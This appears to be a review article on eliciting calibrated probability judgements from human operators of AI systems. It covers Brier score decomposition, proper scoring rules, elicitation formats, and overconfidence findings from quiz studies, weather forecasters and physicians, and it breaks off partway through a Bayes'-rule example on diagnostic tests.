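# Eliciting calibrated uncertainty from human operators of AI systems

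## What it means for a person's confidence to be calibrated

An "operator" here is anyone who labels the examples a model learns from, corrects its intermediate steps, checks its output, or makes decisions with its advice. Eliciting an operator's uncertainty means asking them, by a set procedure, how sure they are. Their answers are calibrated if, over many cases, the probabilities they state match how often they turn out to be right. For example, about 80% of the claims they give an 80% chance should turn out to be true.

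Many AI systems give people no way to say how sure they are. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design assumption that the human is an "oracle" who is always certain and correct, and whose word should override the model's. A doctor who cannot decide whether a shadow on an X-ray is a lesion must still click yes or no, and the click carries the same weight as one from a doctor with no doubt. Letting people state their doubt helps only if those statements are reasonably accurate, and people can misjudge how sure they ought to be.

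### What an operator's doubt is good for

Annotators label the examples used to train or test a model. If they can express doubt, their answers can form a soft label, which spreads probability over several answers (70% for "4" and 30% for "9", say). *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) measured how much soft labels help. Its 480 annotators looked at pictures from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and marked each of the ten possible digits "yes", "no" or "unsure", with about six people to a picture. Fresh labels also correct old mistakes, and earlier comparisons had credited that benefit to soft labels. To avoid this, the researchers trained small networks on soft labels and on plain majority labels from the same annotators. On pictures that annotators disagreed about, soft labels added between one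 and four percentage points of accuracy when "unsure" counted as half a "yes". The researchers put more weight on the finding that soft labels made the models' confidence better calibrated on difficult pictures.

Much annotation now consists of rating the output of language models. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks whether developers could align models better by giving more weight to confident ratings or less weight to poorly calibrated raters. Weighting one rater's answers by confidence works as long as the more confident answers are more likely to be correct, but weighting different raters by their stated confidence works only if "90%" means roughly the same thing from each of them.

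A corrector changes a model's intermediate step. Collins and colleagues study concept-based models, which first estimate features a person can understand, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs, and then compute a diagnosis from them. A clinician who spots a wrong feature overwrites it, and the model recalculates the diagnosis. Since the model stores each feature as a probability, an unsure clinician could enter 0.7 instead of 1. Whether the diagnosis improves depends partly on whether the clinician's confidence is calibrated.

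A human reviewer handles the cases that a model hands over. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of content moderation, where a model catches the obviously prohibited posts and a person with cultural context and common sense judges the ambiguous ones. In theory, the best policy is to hand over a case whenever the reviewer is more likely to be right than the best automatic answer. But somebody has to estimate the reviewer's chance of being right in each case, either from what the reviewer says or from the reviewer's record.

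A final decision-maker sees the AI's advice and then decides. The doubt may never reach the software at all, but it governs when the person follows the machine and when they overrule it. In a controlled experiment, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026), in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found that AI help improved performance more for people of low ability, and that among people of equal ability it was worth more to those who judged their own ability accurately. People who knew that they were bad at the task gained the most. (That is a belief about one's ability in general, which is coarser than a probability for each case.)

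### Taking a score apart

Suppose an annotator answers twenty questions and says how likely each answer is to be right. She says 90% for ten of them, and seven of those are right. She says 60% for the other ten, and six of those are right. Her 60% answers are calibrated, but her 90% answers show over-extremity, which means that she states probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than is warranted by her ability to tell cases apart.

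The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% costs 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.9² = 0.81, so her ten 90% answers cost 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 in all. The ten 60% answers cost 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40. Divided by twenty, the total gives a Brier score of 0.245. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split this number:

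Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

0.245 = 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275

Calibration error is the average squared gap between her stated confidence and how often she was right. The gap is 0.2 for half of her answers and zero for the other half, so the calibration error is 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. Resolution measures how well her probabilities separate her right answers from her wrong ones. She was right on thirteen of twenty, or 65%. The 90% group was five points above that and the 60% group five points below, so resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. It is subtracted because it lowers the score. Base uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers and is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

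Machine-learning researchers often report expected calibration error instead. It averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, whereas Murphy's term averages the squared gap. The gap is 0.20 for half of her answers and zero for the other half, so her expected calibration error is 0.10. This measure does not include resolution.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* makes the terms easier to understand by expressing each as a difference between two Brier scores. The comparison requires two imaginary colleagues for the annotator. The first gives the annotator's answers after recalibration, a mathematical correction fitted on cases with known answers, and so says 70% wherever the annotator said 90%. The second always says 65%.

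| Probabilities stated | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (the annotator) | 0.245 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.10 |
| 70% and 60% (after recalibration) | 0.225 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 65% every time | 0.2275 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recalibration improves the annotator's score by 0.02, which is her calibration error. The recalibrated answers score 0.0025 better than a constant answer of 65%, her overall hit rate, and this difference is their resolution. Her original probabilities therefore score worse than those of someone who knew only her hit rate, though they contain a little information that recalibration can recover. Practical methods fit a smooth curve, often on the log-odds of the stated probabilities. No such correction can add resolution, so for a system that can collect known answers, a poorly calibrated person with good resolution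 is more useful than a well-calibrated person with poor resolution.

Her case is realistic. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. They began with a calibration error of about 0.065 and a resolution between 0.047 and 0.059, where 0.25 would have been perfect. Half of the cells were cancerous, so Murphy's formula implies a Brier score of about 0.26. The novices classified about 70% of the cells correctly, but their probabilities scored slightly worse than if they had answered 50% for every cell.

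Calibration alone is not enough to identify a person who always states the base rate, meaning the overall frequency of the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, mention a weather forecaster who predicts Seattle's temperature on 4 July directly from the records of past Julys. This forecast is calibrated by construction. Similarly, if 10% of a hospital's scans show a clot in the lung, a radiologist who writes "10%" on every report has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.09, which looks good, but her reports don't help anyone decide which patients to treat.

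Comparing Brier scores across tasks can also be misleading. That 0.09 looks far better than the annotator's 0.245 only because clots are rare. Scoring conventions differ too. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) adds up the squared gaps over every possible outcome, which would double each Brier score and each of its parts in the table.

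Easy questions can make expected calibration error misleadingly low. If the annotator answers eighty more questions, all so easy that she says 0% or 100% and is always right, the figure falls from 0.10 to 0.02, although she is as overconfident as before on the hard questions.

Small samples can also mislead. Someone who is right nine times in ten when they say they are 90% confident will still get seven or fewer out of ten such answers right about 7% of the time. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* states that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgements, which is a lot to ask of a busy physician.

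Whether a person is calibrated also depends on how cases are grouped, so Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a grouping. The weakest form puts all cases in one group, where always stating the base rate is enough. The strongest form requires the right probability for each case given everything observable about it. A radiologist could be right on 80% of the scans she marks "80%" and still be overconfident about children and underconfident about adults. If the share of children among her patients rose, her calibration would get worse even though she judged scans the same way as before.

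### Paying for an honest number

All of this assumes that people report the probability they believe, but a badly chosen reward can discourage them from doing so. Suppose a reviewer believes that a post breaks the rules with probability 70%. If her employer docks her pay by the absolute difference between her report and the outcome, she expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

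Squaring the gap changes the result. Her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 if she reports 90%. Reporting 50% also gives 0.25. In general, her expected penalty is 0.21 plus the squared distance between her report and her belief, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A payment or score with this property is a proper scoring rule; Gneiting and Raftery call it strictly proper if no other report does equally well. They write scores as rewards, where higher is better, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that most of the newer literature writes them as losses.

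A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report their confidence honestly, but it does not make them better informed about their own accuracy. An annotator who says 90% and is right 70% of the time may be sincere. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier experiments in which such rules failed to improve calibration. Its own experimenters paid a $4 bonus with a probability of one minus the participant's Brier score. Instead of showing participants the formula, they explained that greater certainty would raise their chance of the bonus if they were right and sharply lower it if they were wrong.

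### Ways of asking

There are four common formats:

- The operator gives a number, as in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), where 328 crowd workers moved a slider from 0 to 100 beside a guide to the scale.
- The operator picks from a scale of words such as "guessing", "probably" and "definitely", which is quick but leaves the designer to decide what probability "probably" stands for.
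- The operator drags bars over several possible answers, which shows where the doubt lies (between dagger-shaped and pointed for a bird's beak, say, with rounded ruled out).
- The operator gives a range that should contain the true value with a stated chance, so that a good set of 90% ranges contains the truth nine times in ten.

How people are asked to express their confidence affects how calibrated they appear. Pavlovic and colleagues cite research in which people showed little overall overconfidence on two-choice questions but a great deal when they had to produce ranges. Partly for that reason, the researchers avoided numbers and let their annotators answer "unsure". A claim that people are overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what they were asked to do.

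### Not knowing, and nothing to know

An annotator who says "60%" may lack knowledge that a colleague has, or the picture may be too blurry for anyone to be sure. Psychologists call doubt from lack of knowledge epistemic, and doubt from chance in the world aleatory. More expertise would not remove doubt about an ambiguous picture, just as it would not remove doubt about a coin flip, although the picture itself is not random. The system can ask someone else when the annotator lacks knowledge, but when the picture is ambiguous that wastes the other person's time, and the system should instead keep the doubt in the label or get a better picture.

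People tend to give probabilities further from 50% when a question seems knowable than when the answer seems to depend on chance. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017) reports a study that asked 75 basketball fans for the chance that the Chicago Bulls would beat the Detroit Pistons on 21 March. Fans asked only about that game gave an average of 72%. Others were told that the teams would also meet on two other dates, a reminder that results vary, and gave an average of 63% for the same game. In a larger study, 205 participants gave probabilities for questions on twelve topics. The more knowable a topic seemed to them, the further their answers were from 50% (a correlation of 0.91 across topics). For example, 43% of answers were 0 or 100% when the question was whether the Atlantic is larger than the Indian Ocean, compared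 with 2% for a football match between Italy and Germany.

More extreme answers tended to have better resolution but worse calibration, with no reliable difference in the overall Brier score. The wording of a question can therefore change the numbers an operator gives, and there is some reason to distrust a calibration result based only on questions with a definite answer in a reference book.

Ambiguous cases also distort the scoring. Suppose six of ten experts read a digit as 4, four read it as 9, and the answer key records the majority's 4. An annotator who says 60% loses 0.16, while one who says 100% loses nothing. Over many such pictures, the more careful annotator looks underconfident. The same problem arises in medicine, where the reference standard (the answer against which researchers score a judgement) is often a panel's opinion. It is common in digit pictures too. Pavlovic and colleagues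 found that annotators agreed unanimously on 60% of ordinary handwritten digits but on only 19% of a set in which a computer had blended two digits into one. They consider expected calibration error unsuitable for such material because it uses only the most likely answer, so they compare whole distributions of answers instead.

### Where a result may fail to carry over

Researchers usually measure calibration in one setting and hope to use the result in another. The question of transfer is whether the result still holds in the new setting, and three kinds of transfer are a concern.

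A person's calibration can change from task to task. Suppose an annotator's 90% answers are right 70% of the time on one job, and someone therefore treats her 90% as 70% on the next. If the new questions are easier and her 90% answers are now right 95% of the time, the correction raises the calibration error on those answers from 0.0025 to 0.0625 (measured as the squared difference between confidence and accuracy).

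Findings from lay people may not hold for experts. Many elicitation experiments use crowd workers because they are cheap and numerous, and *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* lists trained experts and other subjects among the cases where its result is untested. Expertise may do something other than shrink novices' errors. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people who knew more about a subject showed a wider gap between their answers to questions that seemed knowable and their answers to questions that seemed random. Researchers can address this directly by repeating a study with experts, as *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) does by taking Caplin and colleagues' question to radiologists.

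Finally, calibration measured in a study may not carry over to daily work. The novices who judged blood cells knew that half of the cells were cancerous, worked for about an hour and took their test in the same session as their training. Hospital staff see rare diseases, work long shifts and may change their habits over years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags clots in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The drop could reflect well-earned trust or fading vigilance, and the rejection rate alone cannot show which. Either way, a study of the first months would have misjudged how the same radiologists used the tool a year later.

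## Quiz questions and weather forecasts: does laboratory overconfidence describe experts at work?

Much of the evidence that people are overconfident comes from general-knowledge quizzes. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed that evidence for the US Department of Defense and found overconfidence in most tasks. They also found weather forecasters whose probabilities closely matched how often the predicted weather occurred. Designers of AI systems should expect most operators to be overconfident if the quiz results apply to people's judgments in general. But if the overconfidence comes mainly from the quiz format, correcting for it may make well-calibrated answers worse.

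### The two-choice quiz

A typical question is whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The person picks an answer and then says how likely it is to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. After many questions, the researchers group the answers by stated confidence (everything between 60% and 69% together, for example) and calculate the share of correct answers in each group. They then plot these shares against each group's average confidence to get a calibration curve. The curve follows the diagonal if the person is calibrated and falls below it if they are overconfident.

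Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, average confidence minus the share of right answers. In most of the quiz literature, "overconfidence" means this difference. It is cruder than calibration error because someone who is overconfident when sure and underconfident when guessing can have a difference of zero.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people nearly impossible tasks. When asked whether small drawings were by European or Asian children, people were right 53% of the time but 68% confident on average. When asked whether a stock would rise or fall, they were right 47% of the time and 65% confident. A little knowledge helped. People who had studied ten handwriting samples labelled "European" or "American" classified 71% of new samples correctly, compared with 51% for people who had studied unlabelled samples, and were much better calibrated.

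On easier questions the overconfidence shrinks, and on very easy ones it turns into underconfidence. Across 16 experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People noticed that some tests were harder (the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.91), but they didn't adjust enough. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. The researchers also gave 48 people a hard test and 45 others an easy one, to check that the effect did not come from splitting up a mixed test after the fact, and got essentially the same curves.

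Professionals can show the same pattern. In a 1962 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Stuart Oskamp showed 200 personality-test profiles to 28 undergraduates, 23 trainee clinical psychologists and 21 experienced ones. The profiles came from men admitted to hospital, half for psychiatric reasons and half for medical reasons, and the judges had to say which was which. All three groups were overconfident overall and underconfident on the easy profiles.

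### Forecasters and rain

Weather forecasters have attached degrees of confidence to their predictions for over a century. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had graded himself. Those he called "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, and those he called "doubtful" 78.7%.

The most impressive figures come from the US Weather Bureau, which collected rain forecasts nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues plot a quarter of them, with more than 16,800 forecasts behind each curve. The average gap between the stated probability and the frequency of rain was three percentage points for the period immediately after the forecast and five for the most distant period. Forecasters also used high probabilities less often for more distant periods, as they should when they know less. In *Reliability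 of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from operational and experimental programmes in the United States that forecasters can give reliable (the meteorologists' word for calibrated) probabilities for both rain and temperature.

Other forecasters did worse. Eight professionals in Salt Lake City made 1,095 rain forecasts in 1951, and their probabilities were too high through most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect the forecasters were hedging, because the public minds unexpected rain more than a false alarm. In a later experiment, forecasters in Montana and Seattle gave a probability of rain before and after seeing a computer's prediction, and their 7,188 probabilities were also too high. Allan Murphy attributed the Weather Bureau's better results to growing experience with probabilities and to the forecasts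 being part of real daily work.

Whether forecasters appear well calibrated can also depend on how the event is defined. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, had not settled whether "precipitation" included a trace (less than a hundredth of an inch). Their six-hour forecasts were too high if traces did not count, and their twelve-hour forecasts were too low if traces did. Calibration was very good in the other two cases. An annotator who is unsure where a category's boundary lies has the same problem.

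### Do trick questions create overconfidence?

Quiz writers like surprising facts. Most people wrongly think that New York is further north than Rome, so the comparison makes a good quiz question. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued that such questions make sensible people look overconfident.

In their theory, a German student who must say which of two cities has more inhabitants, and can't recall the figures, looks for a clue, such as whether only one of the cities has a football team in the top division. In West Germany at the time, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. If experience has taught her roughly how often the clue works, she will say she is about 91% confident, and on a fair sample of pairs she will be right about that often. If a quiz writer favors pairs in which the smaller city has the team, the student's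 accuracy falls but her confidence stays the same.

To test this, the researchers listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and made a question from each of the 300 possible pairs. Eighty students answered all 300, along with 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. On the general-knowledge questions they were 66.7% confident and 52.9% correct. On the city pairs they were 70.8% confident and 71.7% correct, so they were not overconfident. In a second experiment, with 97 students and a new random draw of cities, overconfidence was two to four percentage points on the city pairs and 14 to 16 on the general-knowledge questions.

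People can be miscalibrated even when their average gap is near zero. When students were certain about a city pair, they were right 90.8% of the time, and at the bottom of the scale they were right more often than they said. Their probabilities were somewhat too extreme, but the two errors cancelled in the average.

The researchers then picked 50 city questions that were as difficult as the 50 quiz questions, and the overconfidence came back. They take this as proof that overconfidence depends on how questions are selected, not on their subject. But they had selected those city questions for being difficult, so the result fits equally well with the view that difficulty alone causes the overconfidence.

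Two other results from the first experiment matter when designing an elicitation procedure. Warning students about overconfidence had no effect. Offering a prize for the "best performance", without defining the term, raised overconfidence by an average of 3.6 points and did not improve accuracy. The increase occurred mostly among students who had not received the warning.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the quiz, their estimates were only about one answer too low on average, even though their confidence in single answers was far too high. On the random city pairs, their estimates were about nine answers too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by saying that people judge their total from memories of earlier tests, which usually contain tricks. Asking an operator how many of the last 50 answers they got right is therefore different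 from asking how sure they are of one answer, and the errors can go in opposite directions.

### Hard questions drawn at random

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, replied that random sampling had removed the overconfidence only because the sampled questions were easy. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had drawn pairs of US states at random and asked which had more people. Their participants were 75% confident and 68% correct, and overconfidence was larger on harder topics. Brenner and colleagues also examined about 25 sets of randomly sampled questions that Peter Juslin's group had summarised. Confidence was well calibrated on average across all the sets. But all five sets with accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, by an average of seven percentage points, and all four sets with accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence,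 by an average of five.

They then ran their own experiment on predicting what other people are like. In it, 206 Stanford students rated their own personalities. They also answered 50 questions about their habits and tastes, such as whether they enjoyed gambling, and 28 questions about which of two jobs suited them better. Another 39 students saw a short profile ("extrovert, intuitive, decisive") and predicted the answers. Some predicted the answers of one person with that profile and said how confident they were. The others estimated what percentage of people with the profile gave each answer. The two groups gave practically the same numbers, which averaged 72.1%, while accuracy was 59.6%.

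So asking about frequencies does not eliminate overconfidence when people use the same evidence either way. The predictions closely matched a third group's ratings of how typical each answer seemed of the profile, and typicality is unreliable when the profile contains little information about the answer. Reviewers who judge whether an account "looks like" a spammer may make the same mistake.

Brenner and colleagues also question whether "a representative sample" means much, because it is unclear how to define the population of questions in a field of knowledge. This seems a fair criticism of quizzes, but it applies less to an operator with a steady stream of work, because last month's cases are an obvious population to sample from.

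Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the hard-easy effect is a by-product of measurement. One cause is that the probability scale has limits. People make errors when they report their confidence, and someone whose real belief is 98% might report 90% by mistake but cannot report 106%. At 50%, the bottom of the scale, errors can only go up. Easy tests produce many beliefs near the top, so people look underconfident, while hard tests produce many near the bottom, so people look overconfident.

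Another source is luck in measured accuracy. If four people all say 75% and would all be right 75% of the time in the long run, two might still get 80% on a short test and two 70%. The first two would look five points underconfident and the others five points overconfident, so overconfidence would seem to rise as accuracy falls, even though nobody is biased. The remedy is to measure difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other.

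Juslin and colleagues applied corrections for both problems to 17 of their own random samples. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by about six points with a ten-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by two points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They warn that each correction rests on assumptions and that errors may accumulate when both are applied.

Some hard-easy effect is almost unavoidable, even without measurement error. Confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy, so because of regression to the mean, average confidence tends to change less than accuracy does as a test gets harder, and overconfidence rises. People would need very good information about the test's difficulty to avoid this. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) worked out the conditions mathematically and concluded that all types of judges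 show the effect in almost all situations. Seeing it in a group of annotators is therefore weak evidence that they reason badly.

Overconfidence can still do harm. Brenner and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who tells clients she is 99% sure of winning but wins only 75% of those cases. Her clients are misled whether the cause is vanity or a noisy use of the scale. For a designer who wants to recalibrate answers, the cause matters less than whether the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same from one batch of cases to the next, and the hard-easy effect is a reason to think it won't.

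Juslin and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of how questions were selected from the effect of their difficulty. They collected every suitable two-choice study they could find, which gave them 95 samples of selected questions and 35 samples of questions drawn at random. Average confidence was the same in both groups. They then compared only the harder samples, matched at 65% correct.

| Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
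|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (Gigerenzer and colleagues) | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| Random city pairs (Gigerenzer and colleagues) | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| Random state pairs, by population (Brenner and colleagues) | 68% | 75% | 7 |
| Predicting answers from a profile (Brenner and colleagues) | 59.6% | 72.1% | 12.5 |
| 95 selected samples (Juslin and colleagues) | 64% | 73% | 9 |
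| 35 random samples (Juslin and colleagues) | 72% | 73% | 1 |
| Selected samples, matched for difficulty (Juslin and colleagues) | 65% | about 75% | 10 |
| Random samples, matched for difficulty (Juslin and colleagues) | 65% | about 70% | 5 |

The two groups agree more on the facts than you would expect from their papers' titles. At equal difficulty, random sampling halves the overconfidence, an effect for which Brenner and colleagues said in 1996 that they knew of no evidence. About five points of overconfidence remain, close to the seven they had found in hard random sets. Only 12 random samples were hard enough to include in the comparison, so "half" is approximate. Juslin and colleagues think measurement problems explain most of the remaining overconfidence, and they limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions.

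### Why forecasters might do better

A weather forecaster gives a probability for every period, not just the tricky ones, so the choice of items cannot inflate her errors. Many operators of AI systems work on selected cases instead. A content moderator may see only the posts that a model classified as ambiguous, and clues that serve her well on ordinary posts may fail on these. Selection can also distort the test rather than the work. If a designer measures annotators with known-answer items chosen because people often get them wrong, the annotators will appear overconfident, even though they may not be on their ordinary queue.

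But the choice of questions cannot fully explain overconfidence. Brenner and colleagues list natural tasks in which people were overconfident even though nobody had selected the questions, including economists' forecasts of recessions, amateur bridge players' predictions, and physicians' predictions of pneumonia.

Forecasters also learn quickly whether they were right. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook by Scott Plous, notes that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. A radiologist may never hear what became of a patient, and annotators often get no feedback at all. But the forecasters in Montana and Seattle had years of feedback and still overstated the chance of rain. In another experiment, two forecasters gave an interval for the next day's high temperature and the probability that it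 would contain the true value. Their probabilities were consistently too high, though both forecasters dealt with temperatures every day. Perhaps people learn to give well-calibrated probabilities for one kind of event, asked about in one way.

Base rates are the remaining candidate explanation. Suppose the evidence is four times as likely if a condition is present as if it is absent. If half of all cases have the condition, the right probability is 80%. If one case in ten has it, the right probability is 31%. An expert who goes by the evidence alone will say 80% in both settings, and will look calibrated in the first and badly overconfident in the second. In *The Calibration of Expert Judgment* (2012, first printed in 2002), Koehler, Brenner and Griffin compared experts in several professions. They traced much of the difference in calibration to experts judging each case by its own evidence,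 with too little regard for the base rate or for how informative such evidence usually is. Weather forecasters are unusually well protected from this error because they have climate records of how often it rains in a given month.

A quiz or experiment with equal numbers of each answer hides this problem completely. Oskamp's psychologists, for example, judged a set of men of whom exactly half were psychiatric patients, a proportion few hospital wards have. Results from balanced sets therefore provide little evidence of how the same people would do when the condition is rare.

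Weather forecasting combines all three advantages, so its success can't show which of them matters most. Rain also seems partly a matter of chance, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people give less extreme probabilities for questions that seem to depend on chance than for questions whose answers somebody could look up.

### Does training on one task help with another?

If the forecasters' advantage comes partly from feedback, training with feedback might improve other people's calibration too. The psychologists Joe and Pauline Adams tried this in 1958. In each of five sessions, fourteen people judged 156 pairs of words as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and stated their confidence in each judgment. After each session they saw their own calibration curves. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy fell by 48% from the first day to the last. The gap rose by 36% in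 a comparison group of six people, who saw only a tally of the confidence levels they had used.

The Adamses later tested whether such learning carries over to new tasks. Eight people spent four days estimating the share of blue dots in a display, judging whether statements were true, and lifting weights blindfolded, with calibration feedback throughout. On the fifth day they judged word pairs, which were new to them, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy was significantly smaller than in eight people who had received no feedback. The result is encouraging, but the study was very small, and the learning may have carried over because the training was unusually varied.

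Oskamp compared two kinds of training on his personality profiles. He taught one group of undergraduates simple rules for telling the patients apart. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%, and their average calibration gap fell from 0.17 to 0.10. He gave the other group feedback on their calibration. Their confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%, and their gap fell from 0.15 to 0.11. Training in the task therefore improved calibration at least as much as calibration feedback did. Both groups worked on profiles they had already seen, so the experiment does not show whether the improvements would extend to new cases.

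The best-known test of calibration training is *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Participants made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. They improved considerably, nearly all of it after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions found the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

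Such fast learning suggests that people picked up a simple rule, perhaps just "be less sure". That rule helps on any task where they are overconfident but hurts on easy tasks where they were already too cautious. Lichtenstein and colleagues foresaw this problem in 1976, suggesting that trainers might have to use hard and easy tasks separately for any chance of the training generalising.

They also warned that feedback based on too few answers can be false. They simulated a person who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a test of 100 questions, she could have up to a one in two chance of appearing perfectly calibrated, in which case a trainer might well tell her that nothing was wrong.

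Geopolitical forecasting tournaments are a longer test, in which participants put probabilities on world events over months or years. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave laboratory tasks to "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in one such tournament. The superforecasters did as well as or better than ordinary forecasters and undergraduates at being consistent, telling cases apart and obeying the rules of probability. People who show good judgement on one task therefore seem, to some degree, to show it on others. This doesn't show that forecasting practice improved their judgement, because people who already had good judgement would also rise to the top of a tournament.

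*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes most later training, including work by Stone and colleagues in 2023 and by Kelly and Mandel in 2024, as a mixture of expert instruction and personal feedback. This makes it hard to know which of the two helped. Such programmes are also time-consuming, and both the tournament training and a 2024 programme by Gruetzemacher and colleagues took several sessions.

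Simpler feedback after each answer has worked poorly. In experiments that the same paper cites, including one by Martin and Mandel in 2025, telling people whether they were right improved their calibration no more than proper scoring rules did. A plausible reason is that people can judge their calibration only by looking at many answers together, as the Adamses' participants did when they saw their own curves. Under the Brier score, for example, a person who says 80% and is wrong loses 0.64 whether her 80% answers are right 80% of the time or 60%.

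## Physicians estimating the probability of disease

Physicians judge how likely a disease is many times a day but seldom put a number on it. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009, first published in 1981) asked physicians at an outpatient clinic to estimate the probability that real patients had pneumonia, before X-ray results were available. Their estimates were much too high. When they put the chance of pneumonia at 90%, the patient had it 20% of the time according to *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (Dawson, 1995), or about 15% of the time according to *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons* (Cucchetti, Evans and colleagues, 2020).

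Either figure is far worse than the typical quiz result. If 20% is right, the 90% estimates had an average Brier score of 0.65, while estimates of 20% would have scored 0.16.

Dawson reviews a study in which experienced physicians estimated the probability that adults with sore throats had a streptococcal infection. Their average estimate was 62%, but only 8% of the patients had one. An average error of 54 percentage points means a Brier score of at least 0.54² = 0.29. The physicians would have scored better by estimating 50% for every patient (0.25), and much better by estimating 8% (0.07).

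The physicians had some ability to tell patients with the infection from those without it. Given one of each, they would have assigned the higher probability to the infected patient about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 67% figure is called the area under the ROC curve. Recalibration could correct the general level of their estimates, but it could not improve this mediocre ranking.

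However, physicians estimating the probability of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain ranked the patients correctly 87% of the time by the same measure. Their estimates were generally well calibrated, though somewhat too high between 30% and 70%. Physicians predicting deaths in intensive care also ranked patients well, but their calibration varied from study to study. The claim that physicians are overconfident is therefore too broad, even when limited to physicians judging real patients.

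Perhaps feedback explains part of the difference, as it may for weather forecasters. Dawson points out that cost, ethics and convenience often keep clinicians from ordering the test that would settle a diagnosis, as happened with outpatient pneumonia. If a physician sends a coughing patient home with antibiotics and the patient gets better, the physician learns very little about whether the diagnosis was right, because most coughs get better anyway. A suspected heart attack usually leads to more tests, which settle the diagnosis.

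### Base rates, ignored or just wrong

The usual explanation for estimates like 90% is neglect of the base rate. Eddy (1982) studied this neglect in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, looking at how physicians use mammogram results to decide whether to biopsy a breast lump. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them physicians still in training, to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test.

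One question, which did not describe a patient, asked how likely it is that a person who tests positive has a disease that affects one in 1,000 people. The test has a sensitivity of 100%, meaning that it catches every case, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that 5% of healthy people also test positive.

Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. Of the other 999, about 50 test positive too. So one positive result in 51 is real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

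P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

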